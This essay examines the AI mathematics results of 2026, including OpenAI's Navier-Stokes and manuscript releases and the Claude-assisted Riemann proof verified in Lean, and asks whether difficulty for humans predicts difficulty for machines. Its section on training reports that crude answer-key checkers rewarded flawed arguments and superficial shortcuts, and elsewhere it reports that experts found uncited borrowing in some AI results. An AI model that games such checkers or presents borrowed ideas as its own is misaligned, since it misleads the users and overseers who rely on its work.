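The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether their solutions always stay smooth or can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version of the problem in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The agents took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about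 OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. A large number of agents worked at once, and the computing reportedly cost millions of dollars.

People were already close to this result. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted about his progress with Alpöge, who was working on the problem in a personal capacity. They had shown that certain fluid equations break down in finite time under a smooth force. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) traces their work to a programme that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Buckmaster alleged that an OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as co-author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck called this "false and inflammatory". In November, on the same day as the Riemann announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge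 announced a stronger Navier-Stokes result, which they had reached with Claude.

OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, consisted of 722 manuscripts, all from one unreleased model. OpenAI sorted them into 372 families. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can contain a main result along with supporting arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. Counts in the 370s therefore refer to families, and counts above 700 refer to manuscripts. Understanding AI's figure of 706 "significant results" is close to the number of manuscripts, so it probably makes the release look almost twice as large as it was.

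How OpenAI got its results matters more for the first premise than how many it got. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Nearly every published result came from a single agent answering a single prompt, using on average about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. The exceptions included a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis and a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, cites a count that found the release covered 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. One result is a method for multiplying two large tables of numbers in fewer steps. This operation takes up much of the world's computing, but the new method is not yet practical.

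A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. None of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results had a formal proof. More than half of the collection therefore rested on arguments that no computer had checked at that point.

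### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function takes a complex number, which one can picture as a point on a plane. The zeros that matter all lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, and Riemann guessed that they all lie on the line down the middle, at 1/2.

In August, Anthropic staff asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reports that Claude quickly gave up and turned to the related question of what share of the zeros can be proved to lie on the line. It directed 60 other copies of Claude and went through 650 ideas that did not work, while the staff offered little beyond encouragement. It eventually raised the proven share from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined the argument, and a third employee worked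 with Claude on a Lean version. Maynard thought the paper contained a real new idea but saw "no pathway" from it to the hypothesis. Even a proven share of 100 percent would not settle the hypothesis, because vanishingly rare zeros could still lie off the line.

In the October release, OpenAI's model ruled out zeros in a margin of constant width along the edge of the strip. Mathematicians had previously ruled them out only in a margin that narrows as one moves up the plane. The number theorist Alex Kontorovich wrote that a person who did this would immediately win a Fields Medal.

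Alpöge's timeline of the proof begins that day, with an OpenAI announcement about what he calls the Stepanov determinant. He and Claude had been doing mathematics together for months, but this proof took them about six weeks. They built on a method Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics that mirrors the whole numbers. Roughly, the method is to construct a function that equals zero many times over at each point to be counted. A function of limited complexity can have only so many zeros, so there cannot be many such points. Making a function equal zero many times over at one point requires controlling its derivatives, but whole numbers do not have derivatives.

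Alpöge announced the proof in a letter, much of which Mowshowitz reproduced, and was fairly specific about who did what. Alpöge had the idea of combining two different techniques that worked together in a simplified "toy" setting, and he guided the work to a part of the real problem that resembled that setting. There they looked for a substitute for repeated vanishing in a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. From this point, he wrote, "Claude began to leave me in awe". He gives the length of the chain as an example. For primes up to some number X, Claude proposed √X lifts, which means a thousand for primes up to a million. Alpöge says there were tens of such moments.

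The letter is the main evidence for this division of labour, and its author works for the company that sells Claude. But he also made unflattering admissions. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he concedes in a footnote that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his description of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

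The argument was complete late on 15 November. The next day they extended it to the generalised Riemann hypothesis, the same claim about a larger family of functions. Alpöge released the code on 20 November.

### Checking, shortening and understanding the proof

People claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis every year, and almost all of them are wrong (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Lean made it possible to settle Alpöge's claim in a day. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof against the basic axioms of logic. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Alpöge's proof passed Lean's own kernel and several independent ones. Two of these come with formal proofs that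 they cannot accept an incorrect argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The checkers also worked from an inert export of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code.

Maynard asked whether the theorem is the one that people had in mind. A kernel cannot check this, so the Lean and Mathlib organisations certified the statement as well as the proof. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reported that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

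The proof is less daunting than its 17 million lines suggest. Claude had already written very long Lean code. SiliconANGLE described how an Anthropic model had earlier translated Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines in 11 days, which mathematicians had expected to take several years. Jay (2026) reported in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the final argument takes up only 6.6 percent of the Riemann code. The rest builds tools, many of them established theories that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. Volunteers tried deleting whatever the final theorem did not use, but this removed at most 8 percent of the code, and what remained would not compile.

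Rewriting worked much better. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a version of about 300,000 lines for people to read and a compact one of about 76,000 lines. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the compact version takes one or two hours on an ordinary one. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Rubinstein checked the compact version too, and that Andrew Sutherland of MIT also got favourable results. It adds that Alpöge, who had said the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages in ordinary mathematical writing, said on 23 November that this was a joke.

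Human understanding is further behind. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in formal mathematics, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." The Algorithmic Bridge reported that Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it.

By 1 December, more accounts of the proof had appeared. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes one by Rubinstein that sets out the core argument in 15 steps. One central idea is to construct objects that must be divisible by something very large but cannot be large. A whole number that is divisible by a million and smaller than a million can only be zero, and contradictions of this kind are a standard tool in number theory. Two other projects have produced expositions of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI did much of the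 writing in both, and no one has yet reviewed either in full. The Clay Institute will not consider a prize until the proof has appeared in an eligible publication, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it.

A second possible proof complicates the claim that people could not have done this themselves. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working without AI on a manuscript of about 940 pages and had shown it to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's release. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, made the manuscript public within hours of that release, in a post titled "Hurried Announcement", according to Defector. Masullo says the draft is far from ready and still has substantial gaps. For now, it shows that at least one person was making a serious attempt, but not whether the attempt would have succeeded.

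### Unreported failures and missing controls

A list of solved problems is weak evidence of a solver's ability unless we also know how many problems it failed to solve. A model with only a 1% chance of solving any given problem would still solve about 40 out of 4,000. Tao warned early in 2026 that models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

Some early work reported its failures. When Tao and three colleagues tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system on 67 problems in 2025, it slightly improved on the best known result in 23 cases, matched it in 36, and fell short in the other eight. Companies were slower to report their failures. Discussing OpenAI's ten August results, Willison (2026) noted that outsiders did not know how many other problems the company had spent the same money on without success. Noam Brown did say that OpenAI had tried "other major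 problems without success", apparently including Millennium problems.

The October release is much better in this respect because OpenAI gave the number of problems it had tried. The model produced 372 families from about 4,000 problems, or roughly one for every eleven. This isn't an exact success rate, because families and problems need not match one to one, but it does mean the model left most of the list unsolved after a modest effort on each problem. The disclosure followed pressure from mathematicians. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, an advisory panel at the Institute for Advanced Study had urged AI companies to reveal the model, the prompts and the computing behind their results.

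Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, argued in The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* that the unit distance result shows rising ability only if earlier models could not have produced it. Otherwise the cause might be a wider search, better prompting, or a problem that happened to be easy for AI. An earlier model apparently could produce it, since the mathematician Xiao Ma got the same disproof from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which anyone could use. Ma told the model that a disproof existed, asked it for a few profound ideas, and asked it to develop one of them. Brown replied that the new model makes such discoveries easier. Hoel considered this a small gain for so much money, because users could tell a model that every problem has a known solution and let it pursue each idea in turn.

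Ma's hint helped more than Hoel acknowledges. Erdős's authority may have led people to try to prove the conjecture, so anyone who knows it is false avoids the main mistake. But Hoel is right that such prompting is easy to automate. In its October prompt, OpenAI told the model that even if a problem was open, "the intention is that you should resolve it".

The objection does not refute the first premise, and if anything supports it. The premise is that AI solves these problems, regardless of which model does so or whether its ability is new. The objection does weaken the use of a single result to show how fast AI is improving. Ability may have risen sharply in the spring of 2026, or released models may already have had it and few people had asked them the right questions. Hoel also wondered why many more problems were not being solved if AI was really this close, and over the next five months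 hundreds were. Even this is not the control he wanted, which would require running GPT-5.5 Pro on the same 4,000 problems with the same prompt.

Epoch AI (2026) has compiled a fixed list of 68 Erdős problems, all unsolved as of August, that could be used to compare models. Every model attempts the same problems, so its failures count as well as its successes. If later models learn some of the answers in training, Epoch can remove those problems from the comparison. There is no such control for human mathematicians. The statistician Nate Silver, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, asked what they would have achieved with the same resources and strong incentives to concentrate on proofs.

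Claude gave up on the Riemann hypothesis in August and helped to prove it in November. In between, Alpöge supplied an approach, OpenAI published its October results, and the work went on for weeks. A better model may also have helped, but nobody has separated these causes.

### What AI did alone and what it did with people

The strongest support for the first premise comes from the unit distance result and most of the October release, where a model went from the statement of an open problem to a proof without a mathematician guiding it. People chose the problems, and the model learned from earlier human work. Experts told Scientific American, in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI also corrected its statement that the problems had seen no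 progress for a decade. A proof that borrows an idea can still be new, but the model contributed less by itself to these results than it first appeared.

The Navier-Stokes result is harder to assess, since OpenAI's agents found the solution while people were closing in on a related one. The Riemann proof was joint work. Alpöge seems to have supplied the idea, and Claude most of the difficult steps that followed from it. Steven Strogatz of Cornell described the pair as "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". Although the Riemann proof is the best-known result, it is therefore weaker evidence of what AI can do alone than several less famous ones. It is still excellent evidence of what one mathematician can do with AI.

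The words "could not" also claim too much. According to Scientific American, most serious mathematicians would never attempt the Riemann hypothesis because they considered it a waste of their time, so its 167 years without a proof do not reflect a full effort by the field. Many lesser problems had probably received even less attention. Tao said that models are good at going through long lists of problems to find the easy ones, tedious work that people do not want. It is safer to say that AI, sometimes alone and sometimes with a mathematician, has solved problems that the best mathematicians had not solved, including several that had been open for decades. That weaker premise is true, and it is nearly enough for the first step of Wang's argument.

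## Hard for one person, hard for humanity, hard for a machine

The second step of the argument from mathematics is to rank tasks by the intelligence they require, with the Riemann hypothesis near the top and most daily work far below it. But "hard" has several meanings. A task is hard for an individual if few people could do it alone, however long they tried. It is hard for humanity if even large groups that share the work and build on earlier generations' work fail at it. And it can be hard for a particular kind of machine, such as a pocket calculator or a language model.

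Tasks that are hard in one of these senses are often easy in another. No one could have reached the Moon alone, but hundreds of thousands of people working together got astronauts there within a decade. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by hand would take one person weeks, but a phone can do it almost instantly. Nearly everyone can easily recognise a friend's face, but for most of the twentieth century no computer could. Wang infers what AI must be able to do from what mathematicians find hard, so his argument depends on difficulty for people being a good guide to difficulty for machines.

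### A ranking that works for people

Suppose tasks require only two abilities. The first is recall and search, and the second is learning on the job. The scores below are illustrative.

| | Recall and search | Learning on the job |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to prove a theorem | 9 | 3 |
| Needed to plan a wedding | 3 | 6 |
| What a person has | 5 | 7 |
| What a model has | 10 | 4 |

Planning a wedding takes little specialist knowledge, but the planner has to find out what the couple really want, which relatives aren't speaking and how far to trust the caterer, and remember all of it for months. The person can do this but lacks the recall and search needed to prove the theorem. The model can prove the theorem but falls two points short on the learning needed for the wedding, so no single ranking of the two tasks by difficulty is right for both. The theorem needs 12 points in total and the wedding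 9, while the person has 12 and the model 14, so comparing totals would wrongly suggest that each can do both tasks.

The ranking seems natural because it roughly works among people. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so somebody with a 9 for recall and search will usually have at least a 6 for learning. Nearly every mathematician who could prove the theorem could also plan the wedding. But this correlation is among people, so we can't assume that a model that is good at recall and search is also good at learning.

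*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* replies that this is a quibble, like denying that a machine can be larger than a person because "largeness" is ill-defined. That is fair for some machines. A lorry is larger than a person by height, weight or volume, and a model with scores of 10 and 7 would be at least as good as the person at everything. But a kilometre of sewing thread is longer than any person and much lighter, so we can't say which is larger until we pick a measure. The model in the table is like the thread. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, points out that without a single ordering, nothing can go on the vertical axis of the familiar graphs that show AI's intelligence rising exponentially.

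The example refutes Wang's inference, but his conclusion could still be true. Two more points of learning would let the model do both tasks, so the gap in this example is small. But doubling its recall and search would not bring it any closer to planning the wedding.

A person and a model working together can also combine their strengths. Taking the better score on each ability gives them 10 and 7, enough for a task that needs 9 and 6 and that neither could do alone. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, many people in mathematics see the Riemann proof as a preview of such "centaur science". If the proof was such a task, Claude did not need every ability it required. But these partnerships may not last. A comment under *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* points out that people could improve on a program's play for only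 a short period in chess, and for hardly any time in Go.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily reach an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. People often shorten this observation, known as Moravec's paradox, to the claim that whatever is hard for people is easy for computers, and vice versa.

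His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made their brains superb at both. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and it seems hard to people because they have not yet mastered it.

Age can't be the whole explanation, because communication is also old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people talk. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, offers a fuller account, which he calls speculative. A human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information, by his estimate, while describing the strengths of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take about 100 terabytes. Genes therefore cannot specify the strength of each connection. They can specify the brain's layout, some instincts and how it learns, but each person has to learn the rest.

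Erdil then estimates how much computation this learning takes. If a brain performs between 10^14 and 10^16 operations a second, it performs between 10^23 and 10^25 in its first billion seconds, or about 30 years. The leading models of 2024 already used more computation than this and far more data, so where people still did better, their brains must have had better methods. These methods should be best for skills that are both old and very valuable for survival, because natural selection is slow and favours only skills that bring an advantage. Sight and movement are both old and valuable. Communication is old, but being good at it brought little advantage while everyone else was bad at it, and abstract reasoning is too new for selection to have improved it much.

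For judging Wang's ranking, the most useful part of Erdil's account is its explanation of why the paradox is surprising. People call a task hard when the best performers are far ahead of the typical person. But nearly everybody is good at skills that natural selection has worked on for a long time. One mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another, whereas nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as a neighbour's. A large spread in ability therefore suggests that evolution has done little to improve a skill, and that machines may overtake people at it early.

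On these grounds, Erdil expected AI to take over software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and research early, and plumbing, car repair and surgery later. The forecast for mathematics has held up very well. One reader objected that movement is evolutionarily old, yet hardly anyone could become an Olympic gymnast. Another answered that evolution did not select for gymnastics, and that people differ much less in their ability to walk and run. The best runners finish a marathon in about two hours and an ordinary person can walk it in about nine, or 4.5 times as long, but an ordinary chess player given 4.5 times as long to think as a champion will still lose.

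If Erdil is right, people regard the Riemann hypothesis as a summit of human thought partly because their brains are poorly suited to that kind of work.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes all of this in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). Nobody has tested the paradox, he writes, and it looks true because researchers ignore the tasks that do not fit. These include tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as judging the brightness of an image or playing noughts and crosses, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. If researchers leave these out, people and computers will seem to have opposite strengths whether or not the paradox is true. Narayanan also doubts that abstract reasoning is a separate skill, since it may depend on common sense that rests on much older abilities. The reasoning programs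 that impressed Moravec worked only in narrow settings with fixed rules. Computer vision, once a standard example of a task that is hard for machines, improved dramatically around 2012.

*Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* reaches a similar conclusion, that human and machine difficulty are poorly correlated rather than opposite. This weaker claim is easier to defend, and it is enough to undermine the second step. Wang needs a strong positive relation between the two kinds of difficulty, but Moravec's followers think the relation is negative and Narayanan thinks it has no predictive value. If human difficulty is a poor guide, though, sceptics can't rely on it either. The fact that people find it easy to plan a wedding is no reason to expect AI to take long to learn it.

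### Multiplication, chess and the length of tasks

The software engineer Steve Newman gives a more concrete example of human weakness in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers means multiplying each digit of one by each digit of the other and adding up the results, which takes a few million very simple operations. A phone can do this with the energy in about 0.00003 grams of fat. A person would need weeks and would almost certainly make mistakes. People are terrible at this task, even though nothing about it is deep, because they have to use the vast machinery of the brain to handle one digit at a time.

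Computers are much better than people at chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue needed 480 purpose-built chips to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and it won only two games, lost one and drew three. Stockfish, a free program, could now easily beat any human player while running on a laptop. Even so, no chess program is nearly as far ahead of people as a phone is at multiplication. Newman's explanation is that chess rewards both judgement about complicated patterns, which suits brains, and searching through thousands of possible continuations, which does not. Programs pulled far ahead once programmers combined the search with neural networks, which supplied some of the judgement.

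Research mathematics probably resembles chess more than multiplication. In early 2025 Newman thought models were not obviously better than people at judgement, but compensated with speed and an enormous memory. Claude's 650 failed ideas about the Riemann hypothesis fit that description. The thousand-step chain it proposed to Alpöge fits less well, because he describes it as a leap that astonished him. An outsider cannot tell from a finished proof how much of it came from judgement rather than search.

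A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. Epoch AI reports an objection from the researcher Tamay Besiroglu to ranking all tasks on this scale. If researchers had measured time horizons on chess, the programs of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or even days, yet they could not have written a one-line email. Epoch AI acknowledges that the conversion from chess ratings to hours is speculative, but the objection doesn't depend on the exact figure.

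The horizons of 2025's language models also differed greatly between tasks. The best models could complete software tasks that took people about an hour. On the original OSWorld, the typical task took people 112 seconds, and the leading system completed little more than 40 percent of the tasks, so its horizon there was under two minutes. But models could also find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

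A commenter on the Availability Heuristic essay suggests that such comparisons fail because each kind of task may have its own scale of difficulty. Each scale may span many powers of ten, with people covering only a narrow band of it. When handling symbols, people may find three items easy and thirty very hard, though both are trivial for a computer. For recognising objects, the human band may lie much further up the scale. If so, we cannot judge how capable a machine is at one kind of task from the fact that it outperforms everyone at another.

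### How far an ordinary person is from a genius

People have long disputed whether these human bands are narrow. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that the village idiot and Einstein are almost the same point on a scale that includes mice and all possible machines. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* sets out the reasoning behind this view. All human brains share essentially one design, and imperceptible changes lead from the least intelligent person to the most intelligent. Moving AI across that range should therefore require little effort, and AI should go from nearly human to superhuman almost before anyone notices.

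The research group AI Impacts rejects the argument. Its *The range of human intelligence* presents evidence that the human range is substantial compared with the space below it. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) discusses data gathered by the group's Katja Grace, which show that in field after field computers took decades to get from a mediocre human level to the best. One way to reconcile such a wide human range with the similarity of human brains is "mutational load". People share a design but carry different numbers of small genetic faults, and a machine with a few faulty parts can work far worse than an intact copy.

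The participants in *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* disagree widely about how much human ability varies. One puts the gap in chess ability between Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest player ever, and the median person at 10 to 1,000 times the gap between the median person and an unintelligent one. Another finds even twofold differences in intelligence extreme. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of units. Carlsen's lead over a casual player is almost unlimited when measured by games won, but there is hardly any difference in the energy their brains use.

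Years of AI development are a more useful measure of the human range, and they vary by task. Computers took decades to cross that range in chess. In mathematics, AI went in five years from children's word problems to results that had defeated the best mathematicians. This makes it hard to believe that the human range has one fixed width. The progress in mathematics gives Wang some support on timing, because it shows that AI can go from a child's level to beyond an expert's very quickly once developers have methods that work, but it does not show that they have such methods for planning weddings.

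### Problems too large for one head

The difficulty of a famous problem may depend as much on how people work as on how deeply they can think. A mathematician knows only a few fields well, can concentrate for only a few hours a day, and shares ideas slowly, through papers, seminars and chance meetings. If those limits kept a problem open, it was hard for individuals but not necessarily hard in any deeper sense.

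The best-known chance meeting in the history of the Riemann hypothesis took place on 6 April 1972, according to the American Institute of Mathematics, when the young number theorist Hugh Montgomery was visiting the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He had been working on how the zeros of the zeta function are spaced. At tea, a colleague offered to introduce him to the physicist Freeman Dyson. Montgomery says in *Dyson and Montgomery's fortuitous meeting over tea* that he said no several times before the colleague dragged him across the room.

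When Dyson asked what he was working on, Montgomery mentioned a formula, 1 − (sin πu / πu)². It describes how common pairs of zeros a distance u apart are, compared with zeros placed at random, where u is measured in units of the average spacing. At a tenth of the average spacing it gives about 0.03, so zeros are rarely that close together. At the full average spacing it gives 1, the same as for random zeros. Dyson recognised the formula at once. In the 1960s he had worked on random matrices, large grids of random numbers that physicists use to model the energy levels of atomic nuclei, and the same formula describes the spacing of those levels. Montgomery had never heard the terms Dyson used, as the Institute for Advanced Study's *From Prime Numbers to Nuclear Physics and Beyond* recounts.

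Sanderson told Patel that a model with expert knowledge of both fields should be able to see such a similarity without anyone meeting over lunch. He therefore distinguished this ability from those needed for office work.

Some of the mathematical record supports this view. After the AlphaEvolve experiments, the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. His team got comparable results in a day or two without being experts in many of the fields. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports a similar comment from Jonathan Keating of Oxford, who said that OpenAI's October result on the zeta function used many things that people had "toyed with" but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine. But the full proof struck him at first glance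 as completely different, and Alpöge wrote in a letter, which Mowshowitz reproduced, that it contains "an astounding amount of mathematics", far more than he had imagined as a student that it would need.

People can also sometimes match a machine's result once they have seen it. Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine used a different and more intuitive method to confirm the progress that Claude made in August, and then went further. This suggests that the result was within human reach, but it doesn't show that Lamzouri would have found it unaided, because a result is much easier to prove once you know it is true.

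If the limits of one person's mind were the only obstacle to proving the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians should have overcome it together. Collectively, they know every field of mathematics, and they have had 167 years to work on the problem. David Hilbert put it on his list of problems in 1900, and the Clay Institute added a prize in 2000. In *Here's why we care about attempts to prove the Riemann hypothesis*, Conover reports that the mathematician Ken Ono compared the partial progress to reaching base camp on Everest. Ono also described a belief among mathematicians that a proof would need "a different level of mathematics".

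But few specialists were working on the problem directly. Six months before the proof, Alex Kontorovich said of it that "nothing is happening" in Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*, and James Maynard said he had no good idea how to start. Mathematicians look for problems that are hard enough for people to care about but easy enough to make progress on, and this one was too hard. Work had also stopped on improving a related result, a 1940 limit on how many zeros can lie a certain distance from the line. Maksym Radziwill said that "nobody was working on this because everybody gave up", as quoted in IFLScience's *A Million Dollar Math Puzzle Just Got a Little Bit Closer*. Maynard and Larry Guth improved the limit in 2024. AI helped to solve a much less famous open problem for a researcher who admits, in *Even more on AI and math*, to not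 knowing how hard anyone else had tried.

This reply is only partly right. Mathematicians gave up because earlier attempts had failed, so the lack of recent effort is itself a sign that the problem is hard. They also worked on the hypothesis indirectly. Hundreds of papers explored its consequences, and generations of number theorists built the tools that Alpöge and Claude used. Slow communication was also not the only obstacle. Every specialist could have known about Dyson's connection for half a century, but it didn't lead to a proof, and according to Scientific American, no one ever fully explained it.

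The hypothesis was probably hard for humanity for most of its history because the necessary tools did not exist. By 2026 many of them did, and much of the remaining difficulty may have been that no one person could master and combine them all. To that extent, the proof shows that AI can combine more tools than one person can master. That matters for work that draws on many fields, such as parts of drug research, but the proof is only weak evidence about other kinds of work.

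### What people do together

If famous problems are hard mainly for individuals, then beating every individual is a lower standard than it sounds. Humanity's largest achievements are collective. No one person founded modern medicine, and no one person could build a computer chip from sand. Such achievements take thousands of specialists who rely on and correct one another, institutions that outlast their members, and generations of trial and error. A machine could be better than any one person at every step and still be unable to organise the whole effort.

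Wang's comparison of the Riemann hypothesis with the atomic bomb does not account for this. *Изкуственият интелект овладя математиката*, from the Bulgarian broadcaster BNT, estimates that AI can now do mathematics equal to 500 years of human work, up from four hours in July 2024. The report gives no basis for the estimate, but even if it is right, an organisation with 26,000 employees does 500 years of work every week.

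AI doesn't have to work as an individual either, because developers can run many copies of a model at once. Live Science reports that about 10,000 agents worked on OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof. Newman makes a similar point about chess, saying that Kasparov was arguably playing a team because he faced 480 chips. Copies don't get tired and can exchange written results in seconds, so they avoid two of the limits on human mathematicians.

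They can also divide up work. In Claude's August project, two of the 60 copies had the key ideas, 13 supplied supporting ones, 30 tried approaches that failed, 13 checked the work and two helped to draft the paper, according to ČT24's *AI zkusila vyřešit Riemannovu hypotézu. Výsledek naznačuje, jak může brzy vypadat věda*. This division of work looks a lot like that of a human research group. It also shows that copies of one model don't all have the same thoughts. But because they have the same training, they may well share blind spots that people with different educations would not.

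More copies help most with abilities that add up across copies. In the toy example, 10,000 copies could search far more widely than one, but this would raise a score that is already high enough for the theorem. If none of the copies can learn on the job, the group's score for learning may stay at 4, which is too low for the wedding. More copies also can't get a factory built faster just by thinking in parallel.

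Human history offers an argument for the other side. People 50,000 years ago probably had much the same brains as people today, but they had no science or industry. The main change since then has been in how people store knowledge, pass it on and divide up work. If copies of a model could keep what they learn and share it reliably, their collective ability might rise in the same way, and much faster, even if the individual model did not improve.

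The mathematical results do not yet show whether they can. Nearly all of OpenAI's October results came from single agents working separately, so they show what many agents can do in parallel, not what a society of agents can do. A better test would be to let a large group of copies develop a new field over months or years, choosing their own questions and building on one another's discoveries.

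## Why mathematics suits current training methods

If difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for machines, AI's progress in mathematics needs another explanation. The usual one is that many mathematical tasks have answers that can be checked, and checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding the prime factors of 8,633 by hand requires trying one prime after another, but a single multiplication confirms that they are 89 and 97. Developers use this difference both when they train a model and when they use it to solve a problem.

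If AI is good at mathematics because mathematics is easy to check, its success predicts success at other tasks that are easy to check, including some that people find very hard. It is much weaker evidence that AI can do tasks that people find easy but nobody can score. Wang explains the success differently, taking the Riemann proof as a sign that AI has enough intelligence for everything easier.

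### Feedback during training

In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model attempts a problem, say, 64 times, and a checker scores each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Nobody has to read the attempts, so a developer can get as much feedback as its computing budget allows.

Training requires some of the attempts to succeed. If all 64 fail, they get the same score, and the program cannot distinguish better attempts from worse ones. The difficulty therefore has to increase gradually. Training on problems that a model sometimes solves enables it to occasionally solve slightly harder ones, which become the next training material. Mathematics has suitable problems at every level, from primary school to research.

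The checkers that developers use in training are often much cruder than Lean. Many only compare the final answer with an answer key, so a flawed argument that reaches the right number earns full marks. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, studied this kind of training on two puzzles that each have a single best solution. In one, the model has to find the longest rising sequence in a list of numbers, skipping numbers where necessary (from 2, 7, 3, 5 it should pick 2, 3, 5). Scores went up, but often because the training reinforced superficial shortcuts rather than teaching the model a new way of reasoning.

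It is not clear how much Lean has contributed. In his June conversation with Sanderson, Patel guessed that it had mattered little so far, since the reasoning OpenAI released for the unit distance problem contained no Lean. Sanderson agreed that models can do without it. Google DeepMind's Olympiad system worked in Lean one year and in ordinary language the next. Sanderson thought Lean's special advantage was that it lets a program work without human supervision. Someone could tell a program to keep extending Mathlib and return ten years later to a huge collection of theorems, all of them correct, though many might be useless.

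### Finding one right answer among thousands

Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance of proving a certain theorem each time it tries. If it makes 5,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.3 percent (1 − 0.999^5,000), and on average five will. A perfect checker can pick out the correct proofs from the failures, so to the user, the model appears able to prove the theorem.

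The result is very different if the checker wrongly passes even 1 percent of bad attempts. It then passes about 50 bad proofs along with the 5 good ones, so only about 9 percent of the proofs it passes are right. Making more attempts does not raise this share, because the good and bad proofs increase in proportion. For 90 percent of the passed proofs to be right, the checker could wrongly pass only about one bad attempt in 9,000. Adding a second checker that also wrongly passes 1 percent would achieve this if the two made unrelated mistakes, which two copies of the same model probably would not.

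An unreliable checker does similar damage in training. At the same rates, ten of every eleven rewarded attempts are wrong, so training mostly reinforces errors the checker misses.

Sanderson passed on a related worry from Alex Kontorovich about AI that writes ten papers a day. Even if 99 out of 100 are right, a mathematician cannot tell whether the next one is worth reading, because finding an error in a long argument takes a lot of work. A Lean proof removes that doubt because a computer checks it before anyone starts reading.

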